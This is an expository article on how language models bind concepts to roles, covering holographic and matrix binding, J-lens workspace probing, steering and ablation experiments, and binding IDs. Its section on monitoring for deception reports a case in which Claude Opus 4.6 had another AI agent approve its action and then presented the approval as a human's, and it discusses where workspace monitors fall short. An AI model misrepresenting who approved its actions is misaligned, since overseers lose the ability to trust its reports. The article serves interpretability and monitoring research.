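| Concept times concept | (0,1,0,0) | (0,0,1,0) | $n^2$ |
| Concepts convolved with each other | (0,1) | (0,1) | $n$ |
| Concepts convolved with roles | (2,0) | (0,2) | $n$ |

Plate tested the method on six sentences, using vectors of 512 numbers. Each sentence vector was the sum of the verb's vector and each filler's vector convolved with the vector for its role. "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.33 to "The fish saw John" and 0.71 to "John saw Mark". These values are close to the fraction of parts each pair shares, which is one in three for the reversed sentence (the verb) and two in three for "John saw Mark" (the verb and the agent). When Plate extracted the agent of "Mark ate the fish", the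 closest match was Mark at 0.62, followed by John at 0.47 and Paul at 0.41. John and Paul scored highly because the vectors for people share features.

The answer was right in this simulation. Plate calculates that it would be right for at least 99.6 per cent of randomly chosen sets of vectors if Mark could be confused with three other people, and for 98.4 per cent if he could be confused with a hundred. The number of pairs that a vector can hold grows almost in proportion to its length, but slowly. With 1,024 possible items, a vector of 512 numbers can hold three pairs. This is enough for one event, but Plate recommends other kinds of memory for long lists.

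### Events inside events

Statements about causes often relate whole events, so an event has to be able to fill a role. This is easy in Plate's scheme because sentence vectors and word vectors have the same length. Plate encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" by putting the vector for "Mark ate the fish" in the object role of "cause". When the eater was extracted in one step, Mark scored only slightly higher than Paul, at 0.27 against 0.23. Extracting the inner sentence first and replacing it with the clean copy in memory was more reliable. The correct sentence scored 0.63, against 0.46 for the next candidate. With tensor products, by contrast, vector length grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Plate reports that Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth.

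Even with role vectors, commutativity becomes a problem again when relations are nested. The encoding multiplies both the agent of the object and the object of the agent by the same two role vectors, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. For example, swapping B and C in "A's causing B caused C to cause D" leaves the vector unchanged. Plate recommends separate role vectors for each verb, which removes most such ambiguities, but not those where a verb is nested inside itself as both agent and object, as "cause" is here. A noncommutative version of convolution avoids the problem, and *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) develops one for a later variant of Plate's scheme.

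Matrix binding can represent nested events without this problem, because the order of matrix multiplication usually matters. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme for a tree in which every parent has two children, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$r_p = M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$$

The same two matrices apply at every level. To continue the example, take

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

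At the lower level, the first child is the agent and the second is the patient, so "dog bites man" is (1,1) and "man bites dog" is (2,2). At the upper level, the first child is the cause and the second is the effect. If the dog's bite caused the man's, the result is

$$M_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} + M_2\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

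and if the man's bite caused the dog's, the result is (5,4).

Multiplying everything out shows where each participant went:

$$M_1M_1\,\text{dog} + M_1M_2\,\text{man} + M_2M_1\,\text{man} + M_2M_2\,\text{dog}$$

The man contributes the vector (1,1) as the patient of the cause and (1,2) as the agent of the effect. If $M_1M_2$ and $M_2M_1$ were the same matrix, the two vectors would be equal and the two places interchangeable, as they are in Plate's scheme. Because each concept's feature depends on its whole path through the tree, the scheme can also represent two events without mixing up their participants.

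A vector of two numbers is enough to tell these causal statements apart, but reading back all four participants takes a long vector. The length needed grows quickly with depth, because a tree with $d$ levels of branching can have $2^d$ leaves. With random orthogonal matrices, a vector of 4,096 numbers and one feature per leaf, the typical readout error is about 0.03 for two levels and 0.5 for ten.

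Wattenberg and Viégas had not found this exact scheme in earlier work, but they regard it as a simple linear version of the Tree-RNN. Tree-RNNs, which were popular before transformers, combined word vectors by following a sentence's grammatical tree. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that transformers could do something similar for shallow trees, since some attention heads attend to grammatically related words.

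### Echo features

If networks bind concepts with matrices, a sparse autoencoder should find the same concept more than once. Wattenberg and Viégas derive this from an idealised case in which $m$ concepts have random directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and each concept is present independently with probability $1/m$. A good dictionary-learning method that sees many vectors built from these directions will recover all $m$ of them.

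Now suppose that each activation holds an ordered pair, $z = x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ are two independent vectors of this kind and $A$ is random. The directions $Av_i$ are nearly perpendicular to the directions $v_i$, so $z$ looks like a sparse sum drawn from $2m$ unrelated features:

$$\{v_1, \dots, v_m, Av_1, \dots, Av_m\}$$

The method is likely to return all of them. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features because $v_i$ and $Av_i$ represent the same concept in two positions. Lists of three would triple the number of entries, and a tree with $d$ levels of branching could give a concept $2^d$ entries.

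The duplicates are the role-specific features that encode a relation's direction, but they are hard to recognise. A researcher who knew $A$ could multiply each entry by it and look for the partner. Otherwise, the researcher would mistake the duplicates for separate concepts and count twice as many as there are.

As a test, Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up a large number of redundant features. The number must be large because in $n$ dimensions a matrix can map any $n$ linearly independent vectors exactly onto any $n$ targets, so a good fit to $n$ or fewer pairs proves nothing. Researchers could avoid this problem by fitting the matrix on some pairs and testing it on others.

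Wattenberg and Viégas predicted echo features in 2024, but they call their arguments conjectural and ask for experiments, beginning with dictionary learning on artificial data in which the binding scheme is known. Their one suggestive observation from a real model was that a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of attention layers had found a large set of features for predicted next tokens. But duplicate features alone would be weak evidence for matrix binding, since an autoencoder may also split a concept by context just because its dictionary is large enough.

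### Predicting and steering

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Several groups had already reported such gaps when Wattenberg and Viégas wrote their survey. They illustrate how matrix binding could produce one with an imaginary layer that adds information about the previous token to each activation:

$$t_i' = t_i + At_{i-1}$$

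Suppose $v_{\text{tox}}$ stands for toxic content. After this layer, toxicity in the current word lies along $v_{\text{tox}}$ and toxicity in the previous word lies along $Av_{\text{tox}}$. A linear probe trained on many tokens might find the sum of these two vectors. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless word like "the", might find $Av_{\text{tox}}$ alone. Both probes could predict well whether the text is toxic.

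Someone who wants the model to write less toxic text might then subtract $Av_{\text{tox}}$ from every activation. How well this works depends on how later layers use $Av_{\text{tox}}$ and $v_{\text{tox}}$. Suppose the toxicity of the next word depends on the current word, through $v_{\text{tox}}$, with weight 0.9 and on the previous word, through $Av_{\text{tox}}$, with weight 0.1. Subtracting a vector of length one along $Av_{\text{tox}}$ reduces toxicity by 0.1, and subtracting one along $v_{\text{tox}}$ reduces it by 0.9. The best intervention subtracts different amounts of each, and finding those amounts requires experiments on the model's output.

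Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as only one possible explanation, since a probe that picks up correlations with no causal role would produce a gap even if there were no echo features.

Reversing a relation is harder still. Under matrix binding, turning "$x$ bites $y$" into "$y$ bites $x$" means adding $(A - B)(y - x)$. This is (−1,1,1,−1) for "dog bites man" and the opposite, (1,−1,−1,1), for "man bites dog", so no single steering vector can reverse both sentences. A fixed linear map can reverse both, for example by swapping the two columns of the tensor product, but steering usually means adding a vector.

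### Relations that a search for features misses

If a network binds concepts by multiplying them together, an autoencoder may fail to find the relations at all. Suppose that the network compresses the product of two concept vectors with a linear map $\pi$, so that it fits into an activation. For $x = \sum_i a_iv_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_jv_j$, the result is

$$r = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i \otimes v_j)$$

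Each ordered pair of concepts now has a direction of its own, which makes $m^2$ potential features, compared with $2m$ under matrix binding.

Most of these pairs would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn, and Wattenberg and Viégas call features missed for this reason "dark matter". An autoencoder would therefore learn too many entries for each concept under matrix binding, but lack entries for most pairs under multiplication.

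Wattenberg and Viégas see possible signs of multiplication in a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It had no general entry for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. If researchers could factor such entries into a word class and a context, the dictionary would be shorter and easier to read. But training for sparsity can favour combined features anyway, so multiplication isn't needed to explain these entries. Direct evidence for binding by products was mixed in 2024. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study of CLIP with largely negative results and another that found some signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

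More training data might eventually uncover a rare pair, but it wouldn't help with relations that no meaningful direction represents. A network could mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them matching tags, which could be effectively random as long as different tags were far apart. A tag's direction would then have no consistent meaning across texts, so a researcher looking for meaningful features would have no reason to keep it. Examining a single activation more closely wouldn't help either, because the information lies in the match between two activations. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest applying dictionary learning to the differences between token vectors, in case relations that are invisible in single activations appear there as features.

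## How do researchers test whether a readout keeps the direction of a relation?

A network can encode who bit whom in a form that a particular readout misses. To check for this, researchers compare sentences with the same words but opposite roles and see whether the readout changes with the roles. Dawlah and colleagues did this for a readout that describes activations in single words. They looked for role information in the readout, tried to change roles by adding vectors to the activation, and removed parts of the activation to see whether the model could still identify who did what.

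### The J-lens and the workspace

The readout comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final layer's activations at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

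$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial y_u}{\partial x_t} \text{ over all } u \geq t$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $y_u$ is the final layer's activation at position $u$. Averaging leaves out effects that are specific to one context. The model's own matrix $W_U$ turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that stands for one token. The J-lens lists the tokens whose directions best match an activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

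A second step turns this list into a feature-based decomposition. Gurnee and colleagues look for the weighted sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25 and all with positive weights, that comes closest to the activation. They call this sum the activation's J-space component. The rest of the activation is the remainder. The dictionary has entries for "dog" and "bites" but none for "dog as agent", because every entry is a single token. But the dictionary alone can't settle whether the component encodes roles. The agent's weight might regularly be larger than the patient's, or a word like "victim" might appear only when the dog gets bitten.

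The J-space component accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, but it strongly influences the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the "spider" direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer to 70 per cent of two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another experiment, they split each concept's vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped only one of the two parts. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space component and 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

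Many later computations can use these directions, so Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which a theory of consciousness describes as a limited store of information available to processes throughout the brain. Dawlah and colleagues call the J-space the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace binds concepts to roles. Their method treats the workspace as a flat collection of concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and they thought it plausible that the model adds structure that the lens can't detect.

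### Sentences that differ only in role

Dawlah and colleagues built their test sentences in families of four. Each family has a target, such as the doctor, who is the agent in two sentences and the patient in the other two. In each role, the target comes first in one sentence and second in the other. After each sentence, the researchers give the model the prompt "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The" and record the probabilities of the two candidate next words, here "doctor" and "lawyer". They convert these to log-odds, $\ell = \log(P(\text{doctor})/P(\text{lawyer}))$, which is positive when "doctor" is more probable.

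| Sentence | Doctor's role | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 0.994 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 0.995 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

The agent comes first in both active sentences, so if the test used only those two, a model that always named the first person mentioned as the agent would appear to understand roles. Across all four sentences, the doctor's role can't be predicted from position alone or from whether the sentence is active or passive, so a model has to combine the two.

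Averaging over position gives +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A model that always named the first person, or always named the doctor, would have a gap of zero. The midpoint of the two averages is about 3.4, so apart from the effect of role, the model favours the doctor by a factor of about 31, probably because doctors treat people more often than lawyers do. Subtracting one average from the other also cancels this preference.

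The main experiment used three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. Each pair appeared in four constructions: active/passive sentences, clefts ("It was the doctor who…"), relative clauses, and datives, in which one person gives something to another. There were 50 families for each combination of pair and construction, for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences per model. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, and only the last was trained to follow instructions. Dawlah and colleagues read the activations about three quarters of the way through each model's layers.

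### Is the role readable from the workspace?

For the first test, Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether the target was the agent or the patient. They compared probes on the whole activation, its J-space component (built from up to 16 token directions), the remainder, and a random 16-dimensional slice of the activation. The random slice controls for size, since a probe on the J-space component could score low simply because 16 dimensions hold less information than the activation's full 5,120.

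At the last token of the sentence, where guessing would score 0.5, the probes had these accuracies:

| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random slice | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space component hardly affects the probe, while keeping only that component loses most of the role information. This is strong evidence that a linear probe can find the roles outside the workspace. The evidence that the workspace has less role information than a random slice is weaker, because the difference is only 0.016 on the two Gemma models, and the random slice's score varied by 0.017 between draws in another test on Gemma-3-12B.

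The control is also an imperfect match, because the random slice uses the same 16 dimensions for every sentence, while the J-space component can use a different set of 16 directions for each sentence. Keeping the same dimensions makes it easy for a probe to learn what each dimension means. To check whether their probe was too simple, Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that could multiply parts of the activation together, and varied the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. Across penalties, the J-space component reached at most 0.645, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 for the random slice.

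Gurnee and colleagues found that information often enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. When they asked a model to continue a passage written in the past tense, "past" never appeared among the top J-lens words, although the model continued in the right tense. When they asked about the timing of the events before showing the model the same passage, "past" appeared while the model was reading it.

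In the experiment on roles, the question comes after the sentence, so the activations during the sentence can't depend on it. At that point, the task doesn't specifically require the model to put the roles into its workspace. Asking "Who treated someone?" before the sentence would show whether the workspace can't represent roles or only lacked them because the task didn't require them yet.

Reading order also affects what a probe can detect at the target word. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", so the activation at "doctor" is identical in both, and a probe there can do no better than chance. When "doctor" comes second, the earlier words have already determined its role. Even the best possible probe would therefore average only 75 per cent accuracy on the active and passive sentences.

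### Why the probes failed on new words

A probe that detects agents in general should work on people who weren't in its training data. Dawlah and colleagues tested this by training probes on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, then testing them on the third. With activations from the end of the sentence, accuracy fell to 0.283 for the whole activation, 0.281 for the remainder and 0.320 for the J-space component, all well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

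This would be surprising if each role had one direction shared by all words, but a tensor product code, which multiplies word vectors by role vectors, predicts that a probe will be specific to its word pair. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two people, and $r_A$ and $r_P$ the vectors for agent and patient. The two versions of a sentence differ by

$$(a \otimes r_A + b \otimes r_P) - (b \otimes r_A + a \otimes r_P) = (a-b)\otimes(r_A-r_P)$$

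In the simplest case, a probe trained on this pair uses the difference as its weights. If we apply it to another pair, $c$ and $d$, its scores for the two versions differ by

$$\langle a-b,\; c-d\rangle\,\|r_A-r_P\|^2$$

The second factor measures how different the roles are and is the same for every pair. The first factor depends on how the words differ within each pair. If the doctor differs from the nurse in ways unrelated to how the driver differs from the passenger, the first factor is zero and the probe performs at chance. The probe transfers if the two differences are similar, and reverses the roles if they are opposite. A model can therefore represent every role correctly while a probe trained on one pair fails on another.

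The labels make transfer difficult even without a tensor product code. The probe has to predict whether the target is the agent, but the researchers chose the target, and nothing in "The driver helped the passenger" indicates that they chose the driver. A probe on the activations at the end of the sentence can transfer to other pairs only if the targets of different pairs share something that their partners lack.

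Dawlah and colleagues attribute the low scores to the probing setup rather than the J-space, because the whole activation shows the same reversal. They don't identify a more specific cause, but with only three pairs, the scores could be low because one pair differs in the opposite way from the other two. A probe trained on the two similar pairs would get the odd one entirely wrong and score 0. A probe tested on one of the similar pairs would have trained on conflicting examples and would score about 0.5, close to guessing. The average would then be about (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, not far from the published figures. Separate scores for each pair would show whether this happened.

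The problem with labels doesn't arise at the target word, because the probe only has to classify whether the current word is an agent. A tensor product code allows some transfer there, since words for people share features and the products of those features with the role are similar. Probes on the whole activation did transfer to new word pairs at this position, with accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644, while probes on the J-space component scored close to chance, at 0.510 to 0.524. But on Qwen3.6-27B, the random slice of the activation scored higher than the whole activation, at 0.713 against 0.594. The slice can't contain more information than the whole, so these scores also depend on how well a probe generalises from so few word pairs.

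### Trying to change the role

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. For the second test, Dawlah and colleagues pushed activations along a direction associated with a person's role:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,c\,r$$

Here $r$ is a direction of length one, $c$ is the strength of the push, and $s$ is +1 to push towards agent or −1 to push towards patient. They fitted $r$ in two ways. The first method subtracts the average activation for patients from the average for agents. The second averages the gradient of the model's preference for naming that person in answer to the role question, and it gave more stable directions.

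If the push makes the model answer "doctor" more often, that doesn't show that it changed the doctor's role. It might just have made the word "doctor" more likely. To separate the two, Dawlah and colleagues measure how much the push changes the gap between agent and patient sentences. If $L$ is the log-odds averaged over position, the change is

$$dG(s) = [L(\text{agent, push}_s) - L(\text{patient, push}_s)] - [L(\text{agent, no push}) - L(\text{patient, no push})]$$

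and the binding score is

$$BS = -\frac{dG(+1) + dG(-1)}{2}$$

The next table applies this to the doctor and lawyer. The first row uses the measured values, and the other rows use invented values to show what two kinds of push would do.

| Push | Doctor as agent | Doctor as patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 | −1.69 | 10.25 |
| Makes "doctor" more likely | 9.56 | −0.69 | 10.25 |
| Makes "doctor" less likely | 7.56 | −2.69 | 10.25 |
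| Makes the doctor more of an agent | 8.56 | 2.31 | 6.25 |
| Makes the doctor more of a patient | 4.56 | −1.69 | 6.25 |

Making the word more or less likely does not change the gap, so the binding score is 0. Changing the role has little effect on a sentence where the doctor already has that role, but a large effect on the other sentence. Pushing in either direction shrinks the gap by 4, so the binding score is 4.

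Any push might change the gap a little, so Dawlah and colleagues used controls of the same strength. One was a random direction, and another was a direction fitted to scrambled data. The most informative was the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef, and so had no role to change.

On Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards agent moved the answers by +0.94 log-odds and pushing towards patient moved them by −0.99, compared with −0.01 for a random direction. But the binding score was −0.014, against −0.031 for the absent person. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, Dawlah and colleagues tried three strengths:

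| Strength | Average movement of the answers | Binding score | Score for an absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

The real push and the control had nearly the same effect on the gap. On Qwen3.6-27B, the two scores were also close to zero, and the push didn't reliably steer the answers. Dawlah and colleagues concluded that the workspace has directions that change what a model reports about roles, but they found no sign that those directions change the roles themselves.

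The binding score has a property that makes this result less informative than it looks. For small pushes, the change in log-odds is proportional to the push, so pushing in opposite directions changes the gap by equal and opposite amounts:

$$dG(+1) \approx -dG(-1), \qquad \text{so} \quad BS \approx 0$$

This is true whether or not the direction is related to roles. The score is far from zero only if the push is strong enough for the response to level off. This happens in the invented example because the doctor is already the agent in the sentence and can't become much more of one.

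The measurements suggest that the real pushes were too weak. Doubling the strength almost exactly doubled how far the answers moved, as expected if the response were proportional. The binding score roughly quadrupled at the first doubling and tripled at the second, close to what a small departure from proportionality would produce. In the example family, making the model stop naming the doctor as agent would require a shift of more than 8 log-odds, but the strongest push moved the answers by only 1.255 on average.

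Dawlah and colleagues checked whether their edits were strong enough, and the edits failed the check on all three models. They swapped the J-lens components for two people, such as the doctor and the nurse, which should have made the model more likely to name the other person. The probability changed by between 0.0001 and 0.0048, below the 0.05 they had required. They accept that the steering result might therefore mean only that the edit was too weak.

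One likely reason is that they edited a single layer. Attention in earlier layers may already have copied "doctor" to other positions by then. Gurnee and colleagues made their successful swaps at every position and usually over a range of layers. Dawlah and colleagues suggest a better check, replacing the activation with one from the sentence with opposite roles. If that doesn't change the answer, pushing the activation in any direction at the same place probably won't either.

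### Removing the workspace

The third test asks whether the model needs its workspace to keep track of roles. At one layer, Dawlah and colleagues removed the part of the activation that lies along its ten most active J-lens directions. Researchers call this ablation. Removing so much might damage anything the model does, so they also asked a question that doesn't depend on who did what, such as which of the two people matches a professional description. The measure is the binding-specific deficit:

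$$\Delta = \frac{\text{loss of margin on role questions}}{\text{original margin}} - \frac{\text{loss of margin on recall questions}}{\text{original margin}}$$

where the margin is the log-odds in favour of the right answer. If an ablation removed 40 per cent of the margin on role questions and 20 per cent on recall questions, the deficit would be 0.2. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

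These are the results for ablation at the target word:

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive result. Gemma-3-12B has almost the same deficit, but it failed a condition they had set in advance, that the role and recall questions should be about equally hard before the ablation. Removing random directions also did more damage in Gemma-3-12B. Excluding it is reasonable, but isn't clear evidence that the model works without its workspace. When they ablated the last token of the sentence instead, the deficit was below 0.01 on all three models.

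Gemma-3-27B-IT needs J-space directions for roles even though a probe can hardly find any role information in them. The model could be using these directions for something other than storing the role. When the doctor comes first, the activation at "doctor" can't yet contain the role. At later positions, the model may have to retrieve information from that activation to determine whom the role belongs to, and the ablation could disrupt this step without removing any record of the role itself.

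The result on Gemma-3-27B-IT also held for two other sets of directions, with deficits of 0.299 and 0.280. One set came from the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens. Dawlah and colleagues say in one place that the R-lens changes how the directions are computed, and in another that it identifies relations where the J-lens identifies concepts. If the second description were right, the R-lens would be a much better test of binding.

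The post that introduced the R-lens, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), by Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, supports only the first. The "R" comes from relevance propagation. Blank and colleagues change the backward pass, the calculation that produces the Jacobian, so that fewer errors build up across layers, for example by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. The output is still a ranked list of tokens. According to the notes released with the lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the model's forward computation is the same for both lenses. The agreement between lenses therefore shows that the deficit doesn't depend on one way of estimating the token directions, but it leaves open what would happen with a readout designed for relations.

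### What ablation misses

Ablation could have missed an effect in the models where Dawlah and colleagues found none, though they argue that the absence is genuine because ablation detected an effect in another model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that J-lens directions only approximate the ones a model uses, so removing them will remove only a fraction of a concept. Later layers may also restore what an ablation at one layer took out.

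In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) use small, purpose-built networks to demonstrate a related problem. When they gave a network a second route for the same information, ablating the workspace made it look almost unnecessary, although the network was using it.

A positive result is also ambiguous, because ablation shows that something important passes through the workspace but not what it is. He and Wu address this with a transplant whose result depends on how the network uses the information. One part of their network represents who holds each object, and another represents where each person is. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They take the first part's message about the second input, insert it while the network processes the first input, and ask where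 the football is.

If the message has no effect, the network will answer "room". If the message contains a finished answer, the network will answer "kitchen". If the message contains only the fact that Bill has the football, the network will look up where Bill is and answer "hospital". In the main model, a language model with 6.9 million parameters, the answer matched the third prediction in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant.

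A similar design could test for roles. Suppose the model reads "The doctor helped the nurse", and we insert part of its activation from reading "The teacher was helped by the student". We then ask who helped someone. If the model answers "doctor", the transplant had no effect. If it answers "student", the transplant carried both the role and the person's identity. If it answers "nurse", the transplant carried only the information that the second person mentioned was the agent. Transplanting the J-space component and the remainder separately would show which of them the model uses to answer.

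*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that divides activations in this way, though it concerns a decision rather than roles. Llama-3.1-8B normally accepted in 46.7 per cent of cases, and swapping the whole activation reduced this to zero. Swapping only the J-space component left the rate at 45.0 to 46.7 per cent, while swapping only the remainder again reduced it to zero. This held for J-space components built from 5 to 200 token directions, so the result wasn't due to keeping too few directions.

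The tests answer different questions, and each can fail to find an effect for reasons unrelated to binding:

| Test | What a positive result shows | Other reasons for a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Role is readable from the activation | The probe is too simple, or the model doesn't need the role yet |
| Transfer to new words | Role is readable in a form that different words share | The code combines roles with words, or the labels don't carry over |
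| Steering | Moving along a direction changes who has the role | The push is too weak |
| Ablation | The model needs something along the removed directions | Other routes or later layers make up for the loss |
| Transplant | Which information the model takes from another sentence | The edit is at the wrong layer or position |

### Monitoring a model for deception

These results matter for proposals to monitor a model's workspace for signs of bad intentions. A monitor that receives only a list of words might not distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model."

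Examples in Gurnee and colleagues show that the J-lens can return some of the same words whether a model is the target of deception or responsible for it. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a second AI agent approve one of its actions, then presented the approval as if it came from a human. The J-lens words included "fake" and "fraud" in both cases.

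A person reading the transcripts can easily tell the two apart, because in one the words appear while the model is reading search results, and in the other they appear while it is writing a message. So a monitor could get some information about roles from where the words appear. This would be less reliable if the model were reading about one deception while planning another. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens useful for monitoring but don't claim it is sufficient, partly because a well-practised behaviour might not involve the J-space.

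A monitor can use more than a list of words. Dawlah and colleagues could read roles from the whole activation almost perfectly for word pairs that their probes were trained on. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, combines simple probes across tokens to recover whole statements. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in free text, which can at least express who is deceiving whom.

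Researchers don't yet know whether results from sentences about doctors and nurses apply to a model's own plans. A plan doesn't have to appear as a sentence in the prompt, and the model is one of the participants. Monitoring might be easier than the experiment in one respect, because the two parties are always the model and the user, so a probe that works only for that pair could be enough. But the probe would have to work with many names for them, including "I", "the assistant" and whatever the user is called.

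## Do language model activations encode who did what to whom?

Language model activations do encode who did what to whom in short sentences. In Dawlah and colleagues' experiments, linear probes on the whole activation identified the agent almost perfectly, at least for word pairs seen in training. But a probe's score doesn't indicate what form the information takes. Some of the information is in matching marks on separate tokens, so no single activation shows the relation. The rest is in single activations that resemble tensor products.

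### Matching tags on separate tokens

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it adds a tag to each token, which they call a binding ID. In the $k$-th pair, the activations for a name $e$ and a country $a$ would be

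$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ stands for the word and $b$ for the tag. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Nobody can observe the tags separately, but their differences are easy to estimate. Subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second, over many prompts with different countries, cancels out the countries and leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this vector to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags, so that the model places Alice in Thailand and Bob in France.

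Feng and Steinhardt did this with LLaMA-30b, holding the rest of the prompt's activations fixed. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most informative. Either swap alone reverses the answers, but making both swaps restores them. This would be expected if the model relies on the match between tags rather than on the tags themselves. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

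The tags also seem fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt erased them from prompts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added tags estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 0.47 with tags from a task with short biographies, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags. Combinations of tags that never occurred in the prompts also worked if the two tags were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. Because the tags come from a particular region of activation space that researchers can find, they are not the arbitrary markers that Wattenberg and Viégas worried about.

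Tags can show which entities belong together when a text describes two events, which a bag of role-specific features can't do. If Alice and France share one tag while Bob and Thailand share another, the pairs stay distinct even though all four are present. But the features at one token still wouldn't reveal the pairing. They would include "France" and a tag, and one would have to find the other token with that tag to know what France is paired with.

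The swap experiment gives no evidence that tags encode direction. In "Alice lives in France", only Alice can be the resident, so a model that represented only that Alice and France belong together would answer every question correctly. A fair test would need two people in each pair, as in "Alice phoned Bob. Carol phoned Dan." The hypothesis does allow for direction, because $b_E$ and $b_A$ are different vectors and could distinguish the caller from the person called.

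Language models also bind items without tags. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they examined, LLaMA and Pythia, but in one question-answering task the model bound the items in another way. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Looking up a pair by its place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of the text but became unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms, one that finds an item through the word paired with it and one that points to the item directly.

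### Reading out whole statements

If tokens that belong together have matching tags, a researcher can use the tags to recover the relations described in the text. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* does this. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", simple probes first identify the names and occupations at their own tokens. The method then compares the tokens within a "binding subspace", a small set of directions in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". It outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

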